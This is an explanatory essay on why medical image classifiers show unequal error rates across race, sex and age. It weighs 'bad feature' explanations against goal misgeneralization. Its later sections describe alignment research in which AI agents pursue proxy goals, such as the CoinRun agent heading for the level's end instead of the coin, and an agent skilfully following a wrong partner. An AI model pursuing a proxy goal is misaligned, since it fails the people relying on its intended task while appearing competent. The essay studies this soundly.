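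Two smaller analyses of "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR agree. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports more underdiagnosis of Black patients than of White patients at a fixed threshold, but no significant difference in AUROC or calibration error. In *meval* (2025), Sutariya and Petersen reproduced the racial gap at a fixed threshold and also found no significant difference in AUROC.

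The last row of the table is a reason for caution. The tests would usually have missed a real difference of 0.05 in AUROC, so the classifiers may recognise disease somewhat less well in some racial groups. Still, Lotfinia and colleagues took two precautions that earlier tests often lacked. They resampled whole patients, because several images of one person are not independent. When they shuffled race among the patients, so that only chance differences remained, a test that treated images as independent still gave a p-value below 0.05 for about half of the false-alarm gaps. They also analysed the hospitals separately. In a test set that pooled several hospitals, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial gap in AUROC, but none did within either hospital.

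Group sizes also suggest that scarcity is not the main cause. Black patients account for 19% of the MIMIC-CXR images with recorded race and Asian patients for only 3%, yet Black patients, not Asian patients, were among the most underdiagnosed. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by the same team, found the least favourable results for women in all four datasets, although there were only slightly fewer women than men.

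Lotfinia and colleagues tested the effect of scarcity more directly by training some feature extractors on equal numbers of images from five racial categories. The median racial gap in false alarms was 9.6 points with these extractors and 8.9 points with extractors trained on the ordinary mix. But the researchers fitted every final layer on the ordinary mix, so they balanced only the extractors' training data. An untrained extractor with random weights gave a gap of 9.3 points. The gap therefore seems to arise in the final layer, or in the patients and their labels, rather than in what an extractor learns. These results are consistent with either a shortcut in the final layer or real differences in how ill the patients are.

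Age is a different case, because classifiers recognise disease better in some age groups than in others, as well as giving them different scores. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant age gap in AUROC for 64 of the 117 classifiers. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* reports much lower AUROC in older patients, although underdiagnosis is usually highest in the young. A shortage of older patients in the data is unlikely to explain their lower AUROC, since people aged 60 to 80 supply about a third of MIMIC-CXR. Their X-rays may be harder to interpret.

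Differences in performance between insurance groups largely reflect differences in age. In the data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of images from people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, compared with 28% of images from people on Medicaid. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, no insurance gap in AUROC was significant, and most of the gaps in false alarms were no longer significant.

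### Foundation and vision-language models

Foundation models have not so far removed the gaps, although they learn from far more images than a single hospital can supply, which might be expected to help groups that are rare in any one collection. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, a 2025 study by Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues from Mayo Clinic and Emory, compared models using 243,331 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The false-positive rates of Black and White patients differed by 7.1 percentage points with an ordinary supervised network, 8.5 with the foundation model RAD-DINO and 6.6 with Google's CXR Foundation.

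Better labels narrowed the gaps between groups more than larger models did. When Khosravi and colleagues used a language model instead of the older rule-based software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, the racial gap shrank by 18% to 24% and the age gap by 35% to 46%. They think the new labels contain fewer systematic errors. If so, label errors caused part of each gap, and neither scarce examples nor a demographic shortcut would explain that part.

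Google's model did worse in an earlier test on CheXpert. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured performance as the share of ill patients correctly flagged minus the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. They resampled the test set to balance age, race and disease prevalence. For pleural effusion, classifiers built on Google's features performed 10.7% to 11.6% worse on Black patients than their average across groups. A DenseNet-121 trained on the same Stanford images did better overall and had smaller gaps, so the small number of Black patients in that dataset cannot by itself explain the difference between the models. Google's features were learned from a separate collection of more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States, and the classifiers could not adjust those features.

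Higher accuracy does not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three ways of building a classifier on RAD-DINO. The most elaborate had the highest AUROC for all eight labels, and raised it from 0.791 to 0.855 for pneumonia. It had smaller racial gaps than the simplest for lung lesions, but consistently larger ones for pneumonia. When the researchers varied which of RAD-DINO's layers the classifier used, the early layers gave the largest gaps even though they encoded race most weakly.

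The widest recent gaps are between age groups. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, evaluates three foundation models on CT scans of the arteries in the lungs. The models diagnosed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in those arteries, and predicted seven later outcomes. Underdiagnosis rates were 63% to 80% for patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% for those aged 75 to 90. Gaps by age were larger than gaps by race or gender on all eight tasks. Younger patients probably have most of these outcomes less often. A model that recognised youth, or just the healthier look of younger bodies, would then give them lower scores and miss more of their illness if the same threshold were used for all ages. Having few young patients in the data could produce the same rates, and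 underdiagnosis rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as radiologists' reports, and can look for diseases without being trained on labeled examples of them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one called CheXzero on five image collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. It underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than others on the "No Finding" label in MIMIC-CXR. The underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. They also examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well in the Spanish collection. The gap between the youngest adults and patients over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of these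 findings, and the gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31.

The same researchers compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert. Its AUROC was above 0.91 for each of the three conditions they highlight, matching or exceeding the radiologists' performance, but its gaps between groups were larger than theirs. The small sample makes that comparison uncertain. If the 666 images have the same racial mix as the rest of CheXpert, about 36 come from Black patients, and even fewer of those show any one condition. The reported p-values, as small as 10<sup>−206</sup>, are far too small for a sample of that size and probably reflect the number of times the researchers resampled it.

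CheXzero learned from reports rather than disease labels, so errors in such labels cannot have affected it directly, though the reports may contain the same errors. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in its features might drive the gaps, but they did not test whether its diagnoses depend on that information. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a supervised network on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones at other hospitals, so training without labels had no consistent effect.

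Not every medical model shows large gaps. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain MRI model whose AUROC varied little by age, sex or race in most tests. The main differences were between makes of scanner. They seem to come from having too few examples of some makes, as can happen with groups of patients, because most of the training scans came from one manufacturer, Siemens. But the analysis covers only AUROC, which would not reveal the kind of gap that Lotfinia and colleagues found on X-rays.

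### Skin images and tissue slides

Scarcity is a more plausible explanation in skin images, because the large collections consist mostly of lighter skin and skin colour changes how a lesion looks. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone and found an AUROC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. Too few examples of darker skin would lower AUROC for that group. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports weaker results on darker skin for SkinGPT-4, a vision-language model trained mainly on lighter skin. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type, but their test could typically detect only gaps of at least 0.074, so their result does not contradict the pooled difference of 0.07.

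Pooled studies may also differ in which diseases their patients have. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of disease from that of skin tone. They took a network trained on skin cancer images and fitted new final layers to its features. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across disease categories, was 0.62 on cancers like those in the training data and 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections. On images with broadly similar diagnoses, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the model, and the worst group was sometimes the one with the lightest skin.

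The errors on unfamiliar diseases seem to come from the features themselves, because images of the same condition barely clustered together even before anyone fitted a new layer. So a network can fail for lack of examples even when the missing examples don't come from any particular group. The comparison with skin tone is weaker because it uses only 55 to 77 test images per group and compares accuracy on a two-way choice with accuracy across seven categories.

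Brown and colleagues found no clear pattern of shortcut learning in a skin classifier, even though it performed unequally by age, its features encoded age, and the disease labels varied strongly with age. They suggest other causes for the unequal performance, including poor labels and conditions that look different in different groups. Pattern hair loss, for example, usually takes a different form in women than in men, and a network that has seen few examples of one form may miss it.

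Both causes may contribute to differences in error rates on tissue slides. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a 2025 study, led by researchers at Harvard Medical School, of four models and 20 types of cancer. The models' performance differed between groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For instance, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

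The Harvard team attributes some of these gaps to small samples. Others remained when the groups had samples of similar size, and the team offers two explanations for those. One is that some cancers are more common in certain groups, so the models become better at diagnosing them there. The other is that the models may detect the effects of mutations in cancer-driving genes and use them as a proxy for the type of cancer, which fails in groups where those mutations are less common. This would be a shortcut based on biology that varies between groups, and a model could use it without identifying anyone's race. Larger models may help more here than on X-rays. They partly reduced such differences in a 2024 study, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*.

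### Faces and text

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compare their results for overlapping groups with findings from face analysis, the best-known case of unequal errors outside medicine. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training data is a plausible cause, since lighter-skinned people made up about 80% or more of two standard face datasets of the time. The test could not confirm this because the companies had not published their training data.

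Stronger evidence comes from face matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as White ones. Some programs developed in Asia did not show such a large difference between Asian and White faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in training matters. A shortcut is also a poor explanation here, because when both photographs show people from the same group, knowing the group does little to show whether they are the same person.

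Biased labels can also cause error rates to differ, as they have in filters for toxic language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that human annotators had labeled tweets with features of African American English as toxic more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive. They had learned a demographic shortcut from the labels, treating the dialect as evidence of toxicity. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. Collecting more tweets in the dialect would not have helped if annotators had labeled them the same way, because the new labels would have contained the same false association.

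## First view: the model has learned a bad feature

On the first view, a demographic shortcut is an ordinary failure to generalise, in which the classifier has learned a predictor that fails when the images change. Relying on signs of age is the same fault as relying on a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. In the terms of alignment research, this is capability misgeneralization, because an X-ray classifier does not plan or take steps towards an outcome and so has no goal.

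The view is appealing partly because one mechanism explains both faults. Researchers have worked out much of this mechanism on artificial data, and they have found similar faults involving cues unrelated to race, sex or age in medical classifiers.

### Why training favours easy cues

Training changes a network most in response to the images with the largest errors. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the final layer's sum is equal in size to the difference between the output and the label (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). Early in training, the output for an ill patient might be 0.5, which gives a gradient of 0.5. If the network then learns an easy cue, legitimate or not, that raises the output to 0.99, the gradient falls to 0.01. The parameters that might have learned to detect the disease in that image then receive a fiftieth of the earlier gradient.

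*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified network with two features, that strengthening the dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to the other. It also shows the effect in a network trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the classes, but only the horizontal coordinate after the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard safeguards against overfitting did not change this result.

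A network can learn an easy cue and completely ignore a harder one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in every image. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied on the digit alone. Their performance fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, but hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the photographs. On simpler artificial data, networks relied on the easiest feature even when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the harder ones allowed 100%.

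A misleading cue may do no harm if it is harder to learn than the intended sign. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) also used paired images. One picture showed clothing, the intended sign, and the other was a misleading cue that predicted the label perfectly in training. When the cue was a photograph of a plane or car, which is harder to learn than clothing, the network still classified 99% of test images correctly with the cue blanked out. When the cue was a handwritten digit, which is easier to learn than clothing, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

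How easily a network can extract a feature depends partly on how much of the image the feature fills. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this ease of extraction "availability" and distinguishes it from how well the feature predicts the label. In one test, each image contained a square whose colour gave the right class 90% of the time and a larger circle whose colour was less reliable. A standard image network relied on the circle more than the best possible classifier would. Race is probably a highly available feature on a chest X-ray, because most parts of the image carry information about it, while a small tumour takes up very little space.

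But race, sex and age predict disease much more weakly than the cues in these experiments predict their labels. In the two-hospital example, a network given only the patient's group would output 0.40 for group A and 0.10 for group B. An ill patient in group B would still give a push of 0.90, most of which could go towards learning the sign. Average cross-entropy would be 0.50 with the group alone, compared with 0.56 with no information and 0.42 with the sign alone. Gradient starvation is therefore unlikely to stop a network from learning to recognise the disease. More plausibly, the network learns to use both the sign and the group, and gives the group too much weight.

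### Hospitals, chest drains and Covid-19

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on data from two hospitals, and it seems to have learned to recognize both the disease and the hospital. The table gives AUROC for three training sets.

| Test patients | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
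| Both together | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the classifier trained on data from both hospitals did about as well as one trained on that hospital's data alone. It scored higher on the pooled patients because it ranked Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's for pneumonia risk, which does not help a doctor at either hospital decide who has pneumonia.

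The problem can also occur within a single hospital's data. A network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays tested as coming from either Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had black and white reversed in the archive. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

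A shortcut can be more dangerous when it comes from the disease's treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH collection, and a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, although untreated patients are in far more danger. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

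Murali and colleagues found a similar difference with their own network (0.94 against 0.74). To measure how much easier the drain was to use, they counted how many layers the network needed before its answer stopped changing. The average was 53 layers on a set of images in which every collapsed lung had a drain, and 75 on a set in which none did. Zech and colleagues had warned that shortcuts of this kind might go undetected even in a test at another hospital, because they reflect common medical practice. The failure would then appear only in patients who had not yet been treated.

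Developers of many Covid-19 detectors built in 2020 took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so the misleading cue predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this design with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The drop persisted with simpler networks. It also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19, so milder disease in the Spanish patients does not explain it.

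DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to find out which cues affected the predictions. They swapped the markers that technicians use to show left and right between a Covid-negative image and a Covid-positive one. The predicted odds of Covid-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds much less. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another image raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

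They also found that networks trained to predict a patient's sex still predicted it well at other hospitals. An external test can therefore miss a demographic shortcut. If men had Covid-19 more often than women at both hospitals, a classifier that learned to rely on sex at the first would also gain accuracy from it at the second. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave gives the example of a system that might judge that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to be ill. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se" but unexpected and not transparent.

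Ordinary shortcuts can also create accuracy gaps between groups when the classifier doesn't use group membership. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) investigated why classifiers detect collapsed lungs with different accuracy in men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. The networks in the study gave higher scores to images with a chest drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed. In the CheXpert images with drain labels, about half of the patients of each sex with a collapsed lung had a drain, but so did 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without a collapsed lung. The drain is therefore a better clue in women, and on its own it would give an AUROC of 0.68 for women and 0.64 for men.

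The networks' AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on the ordinary test set, but not after Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set for drains. This is good evidence that a performance gap between men and women can come largely from drains, but it is not conclusive. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, some of them from non-experts, and the patients' other illnesses may also contribute to the gap.

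Other cues are harder to see than a drain. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) studies subtle differences in how staff acquire an image, which hospital records do not list. It points out that the usual audits, which compare patients by recorded attributes such as sex, cannot find failures caused by these differences.

### What the view predicts

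If a demographic shortcut is an ordinary failure to generalise, then general remedies should shrink the gaps, even if they don't refer to race, sex or age. These remedies include more varied data, better features and methods designed to make classifiers robust.

*Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by randomly rotating, slanting, shrinking and warping the training images. On MIMIC-CXR, the gap in error rate shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. In a smaller test on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, it shrank by 53% between age groups and 31% between the sexes. Features from the networks trained on distorted images also held less demographic information. These results support the prediction, but the racial gap hardly changed. The gaps may also have shrunk for a different reason, since distorting images can improve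 a classifier in other ways.

Other general methods have done worse. Shah and colleagues found that networks still relied on the easiest feature when several were combined or when they were trained on deliberately perturbed images. Better features have not reliably helped on chest X-rays either, where foundation models had racial gaps similar to those of an ordinary network. A feature extractor with random weights also produced nearly the same racial gap in false alarms as trained ones. That is hard to explain if training put a bad feature into the extractor, although the final layer could still give too much weight to a group cue.

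The evidence for better data is stronger, at least for Covid-19. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very large one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that a popular collection assembled by computer scientists contained shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals did not.

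Adding more data of the same kind may not help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the rule that minimizes *L* + *N* × *D*, where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training images, and *D* is the average number of extra bits needed to correct the rule's prediction for each image. When *N* is small, simple rules, including crude shortcuts, have the lowest total. As *N* grows, the most accurate rule has the lowest total, however complicated it is. That rule may detect which hospital or other source an image came from and adjust its prediction accordingly.

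In the two-hospital example, using the patient's group lowers the average cross-entropy by about 0.045 nats, or 0.065 bits, per image. If describing how to recognise the group takes 10,000 extra bits, an ideal learner would start using the group at about 150,000 images. The 10,000 is invented, but whatever the true number is, the learner would use the group once it had seen enough images from the training hospital. Images from hospitals where the disease is equally common in both groups would make the group less useful. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on pictures of coloured digits rather than X-rays, and the networks changed rules in the predicted order.

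Even if varied data did close the gaps, that would not prove that the model had learned a bad feature rather than a wrong goal. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training also made game-playing agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal.

### Competence and average accuracy

Critics of this view can object that a classifier with a high AUROC is hardly incompetent. Defenders can reply that overall AUROC depends on which cases are in the test set. The chest-drain network had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.77 on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in newer models, whose performance collapses on particular findings despite good averages, though a shortcut need not be the cause.

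A high score may also reflect a skill other than the one the classifier's users care about. The pneumonia classifier's 0.931 partly reflected its ability to recognise hospitals, and within each hospital it scored only 0.73 to 0.81. By this reasoning, the classifier was never as good at detecting pneumonia as its overall score implied, so we don't need a wrong goal to explain its lower score in Indiana.

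Langosco di Langosco and colleagues accept part of each side's case. They describe reliance on unreliable features as a form of "competent misgeneralization", which favours the objection. But they also write that failures of capability and of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, which is how X-ray classifiers are trained. Their formal test for a wrong goal applies to agents that take a series of actions, so it doesn't cover a classifier, which only returns numbers for an image.

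The reply is weakest for the racial gaps on chest X-rays. As far as Lotfinia and colleagues could tell, classifiers ranked patients about equally well in every racial group within a hospital, and the gaps were mainly in false alarms. Defenders can still call this a failure of capability, because a screening tool has to make correct decisions as well as rank patients. But if the classifier already detects the disease in every group, it may need only a correction to the scores it gives each group, rather than better features.

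## Second view: the model has learned a proxy goal

On the second view, a classifier that relies on race can still recognise disease, but training has tied its output to a proxy goal, a target that mostly agreed with the intended one on the training data. This is called goal misgeneralization, an idea alignment researchers developed for agents, programs that take a series of actions in an environment such as a game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give a system a flawed target. In goal misgeneralization, the target may be sound, but the system generalizes wrongly from its training data.

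### The agent that ignored the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and wins by reaching a coin at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to a random place in each level, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

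Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. They recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of objective, their term at the time for goal misgeneralization, if it reached the end of the level without getting the coin. They also trained agents on sets in which 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels had a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels cut failures of objective by about two thirds, and larger shares reduced them further.

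A DeepMind team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it had probably hit most of its coins by accident. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned the intended goal and found the coin wherever it was.

The 2% figure is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in three small maze games. In two of them, the standard training method kept producing agents that pursued the wrong goal until the two goals conflicted in about 10% of the training levels. In the third, about 1% was enough.

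They also prove why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose scores on every level run from 0 to 1, and the proxy and intended goals disagree on a share α of the training levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly then scores at most α below the best possible average. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, the agent that follows the proxy counts as a successful result.

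It is harder to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran many more maze experiments, with over 100 training histories, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Their agents' preferences were fairly orderly, even between objects they had never seen in training. In 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would reach more often.

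Two of their other findings are relevant to classifiers, though only by distant analogy. Agents kept preferences from a first stage of training through a second stage with a different goal, which would worry anyone planning to retrain a biased classifier on a new hospital's images. When the objects in both stages shared a feature, agents also came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, which supporters of the first view use to explain bad features, so evidence that gradient starvation occurs does not favour either view.

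Even in CoinRun, the exact proxy is hard to identify. "Reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" both describe the agent's behaviour on ordinary levels. For the 2022 version of the paper, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through and kept going every time, which fits "keep moving right". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, which fits "reach the end wall".

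### A definition that covers classifiers

To cover an X-ray classifier, the idea needs a definition that does not mention actions or rewards. The DeepMind team built one from two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if people can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording its instructions (prompting) or training it a little further on a few examples (fine-tuning). A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if, without any tuning, that behaviour amounts to doing some task well.

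Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other task and not the intended one. This definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want to reach it. The team calls its account of capability provisional.

One of their agents failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is capability misgeneralization. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully, kept losing points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

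Goal misgeneralization can also happen without reinforcement learning. The team gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, where the right response was to ask for the missing values first. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) write that goal misgeneralization can occur in any learning system, in a summary for general readers titled *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*.

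The team set three conditions for its examples:

1. **Misgeneralization.** The model does well in training and then badly in use, without further tuning.
2. **Robust capabilities.** The model visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
3. **Attributable goal.** There is some non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible.

In an appendix, the team writes that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization" and lists four cases from other people's research.

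| Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal | What earlier researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours | Detect rulers | A skin classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler |
| Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital | The classifier of Zech and colleagues was more likely to predict pneumonia at hospitals with sicker patients |
| Detect criminals | Detect smiles | Critics suggested that the "non-criminals" in a set of face photographs were smiling and the "criminals" frowning |
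| Detect wolves | Detect snow | A classifier called an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there was not |

None of these cases involves race, sex or age as the cue. The team adds that it does not endorse the research on criminals' faces. The wording is tentative, mostly "one can interpret this as", and the appendix does not check any of the four cases against the three conditions. It lists the same capability for all of them, "image feature detection". Detecting image features is a much weaker skill than detecting a tumour or pneumonia, and the definition requires whatever skills the intended task needs.

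The pneumonia case does not fit this view well. A classifier that detected only the hospital would give every patient at one hospital the same score, so its AUROC within that hospital would be 0.5. The classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals did much better than that within each one, so it was detecting pneumonia as well as the hospital. The snow case fits much better, because snow alone accounted for the classifier's answers.

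### The conditions applied to a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier relies on race, just as the group-using classifier in the two-hospital example relies on the patient's group. Whether real classifiers do this is a separate question.

The first condition can hold, since the group-using classifier makes fewer mistakes than the group-blind one at the training hospital and more at the new one. But the group-using classifier misses every ill patient in group B at both hospitals. Errors already present at the training hospital are not failures to generalise, and much of the evidence on unequal error rates concerns such errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, for instance, found underdiagnosis among patients from the same collections that supplied the training images.

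The training hospital also differs from CoinRun in what training favours. In the original game, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward, so training favoured neither. In the two-hospital example, using the group lowers the average penalty, so training favours using it. If the developers did not want the classifier to use the group, they chose a training target that rewards using it, which is closer to misspecification than to misgeneralization.

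The second condition holds in the example because only the starting odds for each group are wrong at the new hospital. For a real classifier, someone would have to test whether it can still recognise the disease in every group.

The third condition is the doubtful one. The obvious candidate for the wrong goal is "predict race", and the classifier would have to do this nearly as well as possible. Networks built to predict race reach an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. A disease classifier's output cannot track race that closely and also predict disease well, because race is only weakly related to disease. Given how often White and Black patients in CheXpert have pleural effusion, a classifier that used only race to predict it would reach an AUROC of about 0.54, even if the two groups were the same size. The disease classifier that Sutariya and Petersen tested on the same collection reached 0.74.

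The result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their maze agents learned the intended goal once the two goals conflicted in about 10% of levels. In the two-hospital example, a rule that calls everyone in group A ill and everyone in group B healthy would misclassify 600 healthy patients and 100 ill ones, or 35% of the total, while calling everyone healthy would misclassify only 25%. Ordinary hospital data contain so many healthy people in the higher-risk group, and enough ill people in the lower-risk one, that training is very unlikely to produce a model that relies on race alone.

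A defender of the second view could say that the wrong goal can be mixed with the right one, as in one of the DeepMind team's own examples. Agents played a game in which they had to collect apples and avoid monsters. They were trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In longer episodes, the agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. They still collected some apples, and the team places their goal in the middle of a spectrum. By analogy, an X-ray classifier's goal might lie somewhere between predicting disease and predicting race.

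A better candidate for the proxy goal is to estimate the patient's risk *at the training hospital*. The group-using classifier does this as well as any classifier could. Some classifiers would not fit this description, though. If an unfamiliar scanner distorted a classifier's estimates, for example, they would no longer match the training hospital's probabilities.

This goal fits almost any well-trained classifier after a change in prevalence, including one that does not use race, so it does little to explain what is special about a demographic shortcut. Koch and colleagues faced a more extreme version of this problem with agents, and they refused to count a mere restatement of an agent's behavior as a goal.

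If every ill patient in a training set came from group A and every healthy patient from group B, group membership would always give the right label, and a network could succeed without detecting the sign of disease. At a hospital where both groups include ill and healthy people, that network might sort patients almost perfectly by group, and "predict the group" would be a fair description of its goal. The wolf classifier is a real example, because researchers deliberately chose training pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. The developers of early Covid-19 detectors did something similar when they took their positive and negative images from different sources.

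But the easier the wrong goal is to name in such a case, the less likely the network is to have kept the intended ability, because it may never have learned a sign it didn't need. The networks that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained on pairs of digits and photographs dropped to chance accuracy when the digits became uninformative, although the photographs still indicated the answer. Recognising the right thing is most of a classifier's skill, whereas the CoinRun agent needs to run and jump whether it is heading for the coin or the end of the level, so it develops those skills under either goal.

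### Telling the two failures apart

Langosco di Langosco and colleagues concede that the two failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, but they have a formal test for agents. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, with occasional random moves, or it is following a fixed table that assigns an action to each thing it might observe. They tried the test on simulated paths on a 20-by-20 grid. The estimated probability of a goal was above 0.99 for paths that headed reliably for the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that imitated an agent lost away from its memorised route.

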